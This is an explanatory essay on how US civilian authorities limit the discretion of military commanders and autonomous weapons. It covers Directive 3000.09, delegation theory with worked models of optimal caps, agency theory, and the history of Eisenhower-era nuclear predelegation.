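# Civilian limits on the discretion of commanders and automated weapons

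## Who sets the limits, and what a limit can cost

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than officers, decide when and for what purpose a country uses force. Under this principle, presidents, ministers and their staffs also write orders on which weapons a commander may use, against what, and with whose permission. In the United States, policy bodies do much of this work. These are civilian-led offices that write binding guidance for the armed forces, such as the National Security Council in the White House and the defence secretary's policy office. A commander's operational discretion is whatever the orders leave open, meaning the actions he or she may take without asking anyone further. Some weapons now have operational discretion too, because their software can pick a target and fire without an operator.

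Commanders have long objected that such limits slow them down or remove options they will need. Civilians reply that an unrestricted commander can widen a war that the government meant to keep small. The practical question is whether civilians can restrict commanders and machines without making their response to a threat worse. The answer depends partly on where in the chain of command a limit sits and who can loosen it quickly.

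### One limit, from the president to the weapon

Congress set the present US chain of command in 1986, in the Goldwater-Nichols Act. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) describes how orders run from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president but commands nobody, although the military's planning doctrine places the chairman in the chain. The United States has 11 combatant commands. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced another, called Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

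A limit on where, and for how long, a weapon may search for targets by itself starts with the president. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Donald Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told him to review it every year, and rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum. A president can add or remove limits that rest on policy alone, but needs Congress to change those set by statute. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

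The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is set at the defence secretary's level. The secretary can reissue it to make it stricter or looser, and the deputy secretary can waive its review of new weapons in cases of urgent military need. Trump's 90 days ran out in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued a new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the officials planning the new command wrote in November 2026 that Hegseth could also hand powers down. If Congress did not legislate, they wrote, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The powers they were seeking from Congress concern acquisition and the running of a force, not permission to fire.

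The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy originated the directive and oversees it. The 2023 wording requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive gives no figure in hours or square kilometres, leaving the people running the operation to set the size of both limits.

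The combatant commander, or a more junior officer, sets the area and duration of the weapon's use. Suppose the order allows a square ten kilometres on a side, for two hours. The commander could have chosen five kilometres, or not used the weapon at all. A combatant commander may not use the weapon in ways that its testing and approval did not cover, or alter it so that it would need senior approval and then use it without that approval. The unit can shrink the square further, for instance if friendly troops have moved into one corner, and the operator can switch the weapon off. The software holds the final limits as a set of coordinates and a clock. People at every level may tighten the limits they receive, but only someone higher up may loosen them.

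Hegseth's planners want combatant commanders to have more freedom to choose their own mix of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This freedom applies to equipment and does not change the rules, but a commander who chooses a weapon also chooses the limits that engineers have built into it.

A limit can also weaken between the policy and the projects it covers, without anyone lifting it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's 2021 "responsible AI" tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would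 monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The group that helps teach them had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons. Still, a civilian office that wants its limit to reach the software evidently needs a binding text and enough staff to explain it.

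### Three kinds of limit and three kinds of weapon

The square and the two hours are an advance limit, which is set before an operation begins. A list of permitted target types is another. Case-by-case approval means that the commander must get permission for each strike or engagement. A generation of American officers associates it with the Vietnam War, when President Lyndon Johnson went over the target lists for individual air strikes. Review before fielding comes much earlier. Officials must approve a weapon before anyone develops or deploys it, and the US directive requires approval at both stages for some autonomous weapons.

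The practical difference is when civilians decide and how much they know at the time. An official who approves a single strike can use that morning's intelligence, but the commander has to wait for the answer and needs a working communications link to receive it. If an official sets the boundary a week earlier, nobody has to wait, but the official has to guess what the battle will look like. A reviewer in the Pentagon may decide years before the first shot.

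US definitions distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a munition that can loiter in the air before it dives. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an operator flew earlier versions for most of the mission, and the guidance could keep pursuing the selected target after the data link failed. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which seeks and destroys enemy radar transmitters, has arguably met that definition since the early 1990s.

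An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch and stop its engagements. For example, the Phalanx gun on American warships, in its automatic mode, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while the crew can order it to stop. Dozens of militaries already use autonomous missile defences, with broad acceptance, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

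These categories determine which limits are possible. A semi-autonomous weapon has a form of case-by-case approval built in at the lowest level, since an operator picks every target or group of targets. Nobody can approve a Harpy's targets one at a time after launch, so civilians can restrain it only by setting limits in advance and reviewing the weapon before it is fielded. Supervision adds a veto, but its usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

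Orders can determine whether a weapon is used as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous one. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that an operator must make the final decision to strike. That requirement makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, though it could serve as an autonomous weapon. If only policy prevents a weapon from striking without an operator's decision, a change of policy could allow it to do so with no new hardware.

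The definitions also leave a gap that matters to commanders. A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a type of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected them and who is responsible for a mistake. Stand-alone decision-support software, which finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not fire, appears to fall outside the definitions because the directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating such software as a weapon system in its own right.

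### Four costs and three harms

Objections to limits tend to run several costs together. They are worth separating, because a cure for one can make another worse.

Delay is the drawback that officials mention most. Davidson and colleagues found that detailed civilian review of war plans adds weeks and months to an already slow process. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone equipment, telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should now take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information, and anyone who waits 30 days for an answer must notify the secretary's front office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quoted a spokesperson for the counter-drone task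 force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The memo did not change the rules on operational use, so the complaint is about slow approval of equipment, not slow permission to fire. It also comes from officials who wanted to go faster and is not a measurement of what was lost.

A lost option is an action that waiting cannot restore. A drone that needs its operator's consent to strike cannot strike while the enemy is jamming its radio link. The V2U, a munition that Russian forces deployed in February 2025, may not have this weakness. Ukrainian intelligence reports that it can choose and attack targets without a link. Military leaders, as well as civilians, can remove options. James Steinberg, a deputy national security adviser to Bill Clinton, recalled that in the late 1990s the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide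 options" against terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda.

Excessive caution is harder to see, because the commander has permission and does not use it. An officer who expects punishment for overstepping a limit, but none for stopping well short of it, will stop well short. Vague wording makes this worse. The directive's central standard is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase open on purpose because the right level varies with the setting. A confident commander can use that flexibility, but a nervous one may treat it as a reason to do nothing. The drafters seem to have foreseen this problem, since their definition of failure adds that minimising risk does not mean never engaging targets. Hegseth's memo addresses the same habit among the people who grant approvals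 by requiring anyone who rejects a counter-drone request to sign an explanation.

An enemy can also learn a limit and exploit it. If a munition stops searching after two hours, a tank crew that knows this can hide for two hours. The directive is public, but the area marked on the map for an operation is secret, so an enemy has to work out the details by watching one operation after another. A clear and stable limit takes little time to apply and gives a nervous officer less to worry about, but it is also the easiest kind for an enemy to learn.

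Limits have these drawbacks, but they exist to prevent other harms, the gravest of which is unlawful killing. A weapon that searches a small area for two hours has fewer chances to mistake an ambulance for a target than one that roams for a day, and its commander has a better idea of who is in that area. Limits are also meant to prevent unwanted escalation. Davidson and colleagues observe that combatant commands are largely insulated from the political and economic concerns of senior policymakers, so a strike that makes sense in the theatre may draw in a country that the president was trying to keep out.

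The third harm is that a commander can act against the government's aims even without disobeying it. In 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf negotiated the ceasefire with Iraq without clear guidance from the White House or diplomatic instructions from the State Department. No senior civilian was present. He agreed to let the Iraqi army keep flying helicopters, which inadvertently enabled the killing of thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels.

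### Huntington and Cohen

Two books set the terms of the long-running American debate over how closely civilians should direct military operations. The political scientist Samuel Huntington published *The Soldier and the State* in 1957, and it remains a foundational text in the education of officers. Huntington held that managing violence is a profession that takes a career to learn. He argued that civilians should therefore set national policy and leave the conduct of campaigns to officers. He called this arrangement objective control, and thought it also protected civilian authority, because officers with a sphere of their own have less reason to enter politics.

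Many officers believe that the Vietnam War went badly because civilians ignored this advice, and that the Gulf War of 1991 went well because they followed it. Schwarzkopf had months to assemble his forces and a fully vetted plan, and by his chief of staff's account no civilian second-guessed him. The fighting lasted a hundred hours and casualties were light. The campaign therefore supports Huntington, but the ceasefire, which resulted from the same freedom, counts against him.

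Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, took the other side in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely about operations and sometimes overruled them. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian has the last word. He argued that civilians should involve themselves in operations because the choice of a target, or one clause in a ceasefire, can settle the political result of a war. Generals also disagree with one another, so a leader who defers to them must still choose which one to follow. On Vietnam, Cohen faulted Johnson less for meddling than for failing to press his generals on whether their strategy could work. One objection is that Cohen's four leaders were exceptional, and an average minister with the same habits might do serious damage.

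Davidson and colleagues are closer to Cohen's view, for practical reasons. Officers want a clear objective before they plan in detail, but a president wants to know the costs and risks of each option before choosing an objective. Only repeated conversation can resolve this. Peter Feaver later tried to explain when such questioning is worthwhile with his agency theory, which treats officers as agents whom civilians must decide how closely to monitor.

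Huntington's case for discretion rests on the officer's training and sense of responsibility, which a munition lacks. His argument supports discretion for the commander who draws the square on the map, but gives no reason to extend it to the software. Cohen's dialogue is also between people, and it lets a president question a general halfway through a campaign. That is impossible with a Harpy in flight, so civilians must ask what it will do before launch, when they know least about the battle it will meet.

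## A model of how much discretion to grant

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies and regulators, which they call delegation, since the late 1970s. A principal has the right to decide, but only her agent can see the situation, and he wants something slightly different from what she wants. She cannot pay him according to how well he decides, so she can only restrict which actions he may take, and he picks the permitted action he likes best. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). If the principal is a civilian policy body and the agent is a commander, the set of permitted actions is a limit set in advance, and the model can be used to calculate how tight it should be.

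### The best cap

Suppose a crisis calls for a strike of size θ, where 0 means holding fire and 1 means the largest strike civilians would want. Every value in between is equally likely, and only the commander learns which one is right. Civilians want a strike of size θ. The commander wants θ + b, where b is his bias, perhaps because he answers for winning in his own theatre while civilians also worry about drawing in another country. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strike and the one that side wanted, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

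A commander with full discretion always overshoots by b, which gives the civilians a loss of b². If they give him a single fixed order instead, the best one is 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With b = 0.2, their loss under full discretion is only 0.040, because the commander's knowledge reduces the loss by more than his bias adds to it. This remains true until b reaches about 0.29.

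A cap does better than either. Call it c. The commander chooses θ + b whenever that is below c, and c otherwise. For θ between 0 and c − b, the civilians lose b² each time. For higher values they lose (c − θ)². Averaging over all the values of θ gives

expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The loss is smallest where that rate is zero, at c = 1 − b, and the expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3. If b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8.

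| Order to the commander (b = 0.2) | Expected loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Any strike up to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.04 |
| Fixed order of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a simpler way to find the same answer. The best cap is the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the cap was binding. Here the cap binds when θ is above 0.6, so the best cap is the average of the values from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.8. Ball and Gao also show that a more biased agent should get a lower cap. Once b reaches 0.5, the cap is so low that the commander always chooses it, which is equivalent to giving him a fixed order.

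Holmström proved that an unbroken range of permitted actions is best in the simple case above, and later work tested how far this result depends on the assumptions. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the bias vary with the situation. According to Ball and Gao's account, an unbroken range remains best if the bias varies only a little, but if it varies a lot the principal should permit just two actions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that in a much wider class of cases a range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. All of this work assumes that the principal commits to the permitted set and does not raise the cap whenever a commander asks, which would soon lead commanders to ask every time.

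The 0.8 cap binds in 40% of cases. In half of those, with θ between 0.6 and 0.8, it stops the commander from ordering a larger strike than the civilians want. In the other half, which is 20% of all cases, it blocks a strike that the civilians themselves would have ordered. A commander who complains after such a case that the limit prevented an adequate response is correct, but this does not make the limit a mistake, because without it he would have ordered a larger strike than the civilians wanted. If θ is 0.9, the cap produces a strike of 0.8, which is 0.1 too small, while a free commander would have chosen 1.1, which is 0.2 too large. Even when θ is 1, the cap does no worse than full discretion, since both miss by 0.2.

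This result assumes that too little force is no worse than too much. That may not hold in air defence, for example, where too little force could mean losing a ship. If a shortfall is four times as bad as an overshoot of the same size, the best cap rises to 0.9. This cap still beats full discretion, but by a smaller margin (an expected loss of 0.032 against 0.040).

The bias b can also be negative. For example, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs who did not want to offer Clinton options against terrorist groups wanted less force than some civilians did. The best limit is then a floor on force rather than a cap, but a floor is hard to enforce because an officer can say that no suitable target appeared.

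### Obedience and effort

The delegation model assumes that the commander stays under the cap. Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, drops this assumption. In his account, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. He calls doing what civilians want "working" and anything else "shirking", which need not involve laziness. An officer who energetically pursues a campaign the president did not ask for is shirking, and so is one who tries to put the president off a mission by exaggerating how many troops it would need.

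According to the review article *Agency Theory*, Feaver assumes that officers care about honour, autonomy and particular policies (they prefer not to risk lives needlessly and want overwhelming superiority in battle). Honour inclines them to obey. Huntington relied heavily on it, but Feaver treats it as one influence among several.

Civilians have many ways of monitoring officers. They can narrow what they delegate by writing rules of engagement or drawing up the plans themselves, and they can choose whom to promote. Journalists, think tanks and rival services may report misconduct without being asked, and civilians can add audits, hearings and compulsory reports. As a last resort, civilians can take authority back. Since officers value autonomy, civilians can also reward good conduct by monitoring less closely.

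According to the summary of Feaver's theory in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, civilians are likely to monitor the military less intrusively when monitoring costs more. Better communications have lowered that cost. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) compare limited uses of force from different technological eras and argue that officers who see their autonomy disappearing bargain tacitly with the president over how many resources to commit. Closer monitoring may therefore shift a disagreement from how an operation is conducted to how large it is.

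Punishment is less certain than monitoring. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined two cases in which they saw little doubt that a general had been insubordinate: Douglas MacArthur's conduct in the Korean War and Colin Powell's resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An officer who saw Powell keep his post may discount the threat of punishment.

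Feaver holds that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong". The delegation model follows the same principle, because θ is the strike civilians want, whether or not it is the wisest. Many officers would object that part of what the model counts as bias is expertise. This is a fair criticism of b, since a commander may want a larger strike because he knows small ones fail. It is a weaker argument for full discretion, because civilians still have to decide how much of the difference between his preferred strike and theirs is expertise.

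Close control can also make a commander less useful. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can overrule any proposal. But if she knows too little to judge it, she will approve it for fear of picking something worse, and the subordinate then has real authority. Overload and urgency have this effect because they leave her no time to study the proposal.

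Their model also shows how interference weakens initiative. Suppose an officer must work to find a good plan, his superior has an even chance of learning enough to impose her own, and her plan is worth half as much to him as his own. Finding a plan adds only half of its value to what he can expect if she can overrule him, because she will discard it half the time, but three-quarters if she cannot. He therefore works harder when he has the final say. He may also tell her more, because a subordinate whose goals are far from his superior's has reason to withhold information that would help her overrule him.

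Supervision does not always have this effect. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking simply improves behaviour. Checking afterwards whether a commander stayed inside his permitted area is closer to these cases and should not discourage good planning within it, but reworking his target list every morning probably will. On this point the theory favours advance limits over case-by-case approval. The American Interest's *mission orders and bureaucratic autonomy* (2013) gives a military example of this approach in the US Army's "mission orders", which state the aim and leave the method to the subordinate.

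Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop him later at some cost. The superior will therefore intervene only when the harm is large. Like Cohen's dialogue, this arrangement suits a long campaign but not a missile strike, which can't be stopped after the missile has hit.

### Machines as agents

The loss of initiative that Aghion and Tirole describe does not occur in the munition itself, because overruling it does not discourage it. Punishment cannot deter it either, since it has no career to protect, and only the people who built, approved or launched it can be punished. Testing before fielding takes the place of choosing officers for promotion, and software can enforce a permitted set of actions more strictly than a written order can.

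Machines can still be biased in the model's sense, because the objective in the software may differ from what its users want. Engineers might train a munition to find and destroy as many armoured vehicles as possible, when its users want to stop an advance with few civilian deaths. The two aims may hardly differ in open desert but may differ greatly in a town. Melumad and Shibano found that an unbroken range can stop being the best limit when bias varies sharply with the situation, as it does here. It might be safer to allow the munition only two options, striking one type of target or holding fire.

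In an extreme case, the software's objective ignores the facts that matter to its users. An example would be a munition that scores every tank equally, including one whose crew is surrendering. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) covers agents like this, whose preferences are the same in every situation. It examines a veto arrangement, in which the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or falls back on another option. Giving such an agent a range of actions gains the principal nothing, because the agent makes the same choice from it every time. Narrowing the munition's range of actions would reduce the damage, but the munition still would not distinguish a surrendering crew from a fighting one.

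Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 officers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking an ambulance for a target. On average one will make this mistake, and it is very unlikely that many will. Now suppose 100 munitions run identical software, with a 1% chance that a shared fault makes all of them attack ambulances. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, as in the delegation model, the expected harm from the munitions is about 50 times as great. Real faults will rarely be fully shared or fully independent. Still, a limit that is sensible for one munition may be far too loose for 100, and civilians may need to cap the number in use at once as well as what each may do.

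### Delay, enemies and misjudged bias

The model leaves out the time that approval takes, because a cap works without anyone waiting. To allow roughly for that delay, suppose that civilians approve exactly the strike they want, but the right strike changes by an amount d before their answer arrives. Their loss is then d², which is lower than the 0.029 under the best cap only if d is less than about 0.17. The cap will therefore be better in a fast crisis, though approval may be better in a slow one.

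The model also assumes that situations arise by chance, but an enemy can help create them. An enemy who learns that the cap is 0.8 can try to create situations that call for more, so the limit could block a wanted response in most cases instead of 20% of them. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who has no idea how likely each situation is and wants to minimize the loss in the worst one. They prove that for b up to 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions beats full discretion on this test. The 0.8 cap only equals it, as the last column of the table shows.

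Random limits do better than fixed ones if the enemy cannot see which limit is in force. With b = 0.5, He and colleagues give the agent a fixed order of 0.25 a third of the time and a choice between 0.5 and 1 otherwise, which lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19. Their best rule always permits one low default action, forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range with random ends. But the benefit depends heavily on the bias, b. At b = 0.2, their formula gives a loss of 0.0393, against 0.0400 for a fixed limit. That gain hardly seems worth the confusion of giving commanders random limits, when keeping a fixed limit secret is simpler.

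Civilians can also misjudge the bias, b. Suppose the true bias is 0.2. If they think it is 0.1, they set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.031, only slightly more than with the right cap. If they think it is 0.4, they set the cap at 0.6 and lose 0.040, the same as with no cap. For other values in the model too, a cap helps only if civilians overestimate the bias by less than a factor of two.

Civilians may also set a loose limit for reasons unrelated to b. *Principals with Agency* examined American policy on special operations forces, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Presidents ended up with the military's preferred policy even on cyber and nuclear questions, where they had other credible sources of advice. The most likely reason, according to the article, is that opposing military advice is politically damaging. Civilians can at least measure a machine's bias by testing it, but the measurement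 holds only for conditions like those in the tests.

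## Authority to use nuclear weapons granted in advance

Since 1948 American policy has reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. But an enemy might kill the president, or cut his communications, before he could give an order. From 1956 presidents guarded against that risk with predelegation, which gave certain commanders authority to use the weapons in stated circumstances. The instructions also set limits in advance by specifying who could act, after what kind of attack and against which targets. The State Department, the Pentagon and President Dwight Eisenhower argued over the wording for more than three years.

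### NSC 30

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the civilian secretary of the army, asked for a formal study of atomic warfare. The President and the Bomb's online entry *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* includes his request. Royall noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use the bomb "on their own initiative", or the government might reserve the decision for the president or another official. He wanted a clear answer so that there would be "no delay in acting" after a sudden attack. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. One of its officials, Edmund Gullion, thought the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs had to make the decision.

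The National Security Council took up the question that September, during the Berlin airlift, in a draft report, NSC 30. It reserved the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". NSC 30 did not specify when that might be, arguing that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war and so "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". It conceded that an advance decision would help military planners somewhat, but considered it inessential because they would prepare to use every weapon anyway. The report also warned that a public debate might confront Americans with a moral question too early, and that any hint of hesitation would reach Moscow and could provoke the aggression the bomb was meant to deter. It left targeting mainly to military planners, with some political oversight, and detailed civilian guidance came later.

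Royall therefore learned who would decide, but not whether the decision would be quick. John Hickerson, who ran the State Department's Office of European Affairs, warned that incomplete planning could force the president to decide "on a very few hours' notice". Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, added that public opinion might force a reluctant president to use the bomb if that would shorten the war and save American lives. NSC 30 kept all the president's options open, but he would have to choose among them under pressure.

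### Custody and air defence

The president also had physical control of nuclear weapons in 1948. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and let it deliver weapons to the armed forces only when the president directed it to. Commanders therefore could not use nuclear weapons until the president had released them, even if they had orders to.

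This barrier weakened during the 1950s. Eisenhower's basic security policy of 1953 treated nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in the event of hostilities. The State and Defense departments disagreed about what that meant (Smith, *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*). In March 1956 the defence secretary complained to Eisenhower about the procedure for transferring weapons from the commission in an emergency. He warned that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown that "serious delays" were possible even without enemy disruption (Department of Defense, 1956). He added that moving a weapon did not imply permission to use it.

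Air defence provided the first case for going further. A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in February 1955 that defenders should engage Soviet bombers as far from their targets as possible. The time between detection and interception would be too short to consult the president, so the panel asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the scientists expected little harm on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. (The Archive is a private research centre in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.)

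The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”* reproduces a sentence added to the basic security policy early in 1956 that left it to the president to decide what authorization to give in advance. On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack over the United States, its territories and the coastal zones in which aircraft had to identify themselves. He meant to keep this secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, told a magazine that he would not have to wire Washington first. He said his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

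Partridge had the strongest case of any commander for predelegation. His weapons were useful for only a few minutes and would explode mostly over North America, so a mistake was less likely to start a war than a mistaken strike on the Soviet Union. Even so, predelegation reduced civilian choice in a way nobody seems to have planned. The historian Christopher Bright found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only, but did not realise how completely the air-defence plans had come to rely on nuclear ones.

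### Drafting the instructions, 1957 to 1959

Eisenhower asked the State and Defense departments in March 1956 for a broader policy on advance authorization, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Wellerstein (2020), in *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 draft of the policy, which applied when "in the judgment of the operational commander" there was no time for a presidential decision. The draft ruled out a nuclear response to minor attacks or to attacks on minor forces. It also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

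On 15 May 1957 two senior State Department officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept predelegation to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, in case an attack cut it off from the president. Eisenhower approved the new authorization a week later. According to James Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, it covered air and sea attacks on the United States, attacks by the Soviet Union, China or their allies on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. But it would take effect only when Defense had written implementing instructions, State had agreed to them and the president had approved them.

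State used this position to argue that the authority should be subject to present and future agreements with allies, since American forces were based in countries whose governments might object to a nuclear war starting from their soil. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, recounts a meeting on 27 June 1958 at which Dulles also warned that if the instructions leaked, allies might restrict the weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower thought that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a fast response might require "greater delegation". Only six or seven commanders would see the instructions.

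He settled the dispute by giving each department a task. Defense had to forbid any use of the weapons that would violate an agreement with the host country. State had to review those agreements and seek changes to any that might "impede U.S. forces in foreign territory in exercising the right to defend themselves". The Pentagon's fear that the wording would hamper a response evidently influenced the decision, but the solution was to renegotiate the agreement with the ally rather than let the commander ignore it. Defense also gained a looser clause on one use of the weapons. An earlier draft had made that use "subject to the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved". The August 1958 draft made it subject only to "applicable agreements or understandings", so a commander needed consent only where an agreement required it. Lay pointed out the change, and Eisenhower let it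 stand.

Eisenhower was much harder on the rest of the draft. *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* describes the hour and a half that Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant, spent going through it with him in September 1958. One paragraph gave a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater as an example of an attack. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this. He said that the navy had other ways to deal with a submarine and that the intrusion was comparable to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.

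Another paragraph let commanders strike "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay had noticed that with long-range weapons such defence could become indistinguishable from retaliation. Eisenhower sent the paragraph back because he did not want an attack on American forces overseas to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union unless the continental United States was involved or threatened.

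He also worried about false alarms, and recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news. A commander had to know that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred, and the instructions had to specify how he would authenticate it. Eisenhower also inserted "clearly" into the opening condition, so that commanders could act only when time and circumstances clearly did not permit a decision by the president. This was stricter than the 1957 draft, but a commander who had lost contact with Washington would still have to judge for himself whether the situation was clear.

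Eisenhower was still uneasy in December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he asked at a meeting that month whether the instructions applied only to nuclear attacks. Gray told him that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether, if a submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He cited the 1937 sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want a commander to turn into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, replied that the text stated only principles and that the president would approve separate instructions for each commander.

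Eisenhower felt that control over the weapons was slipping as the Pentagon spread them among more bases. At the same meeting, General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal weakened control, but said that weapons commanders did not have nearby in an emergency "may not arrive in time". Eisenhower approved the dispersal plan. He had few reservations about dispersing anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons, but wanted a careful review of the protective arrangements for the large bombs.

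### What commanders could do

Eisenhower approved the instructions to individual commanders in late 1959. He told Thomas Gates, then deputy defence secretary, to brief them in person so that they would all be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* retained Eisenhower's word "clearly". The authority was for "circumstances of grave necessity" and lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required that commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, a safeguard that had no equivalent for missiles.

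Host countries kept some influence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* made the commander's advance authority subject to any applicable agreement with the host country. For American air-defence weapons in Britain, Herter (1959) and the defence secretary proposed that the American and British governments first agree on rules of interception and engagement.

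President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version of the advance authorization in March 1964. It was basically the same as Eisenhower's, which John F. Kennedy had left in force. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to both Kennedy and Johnson, condensed it to a page in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president first? | Permitted targets |
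|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from the air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
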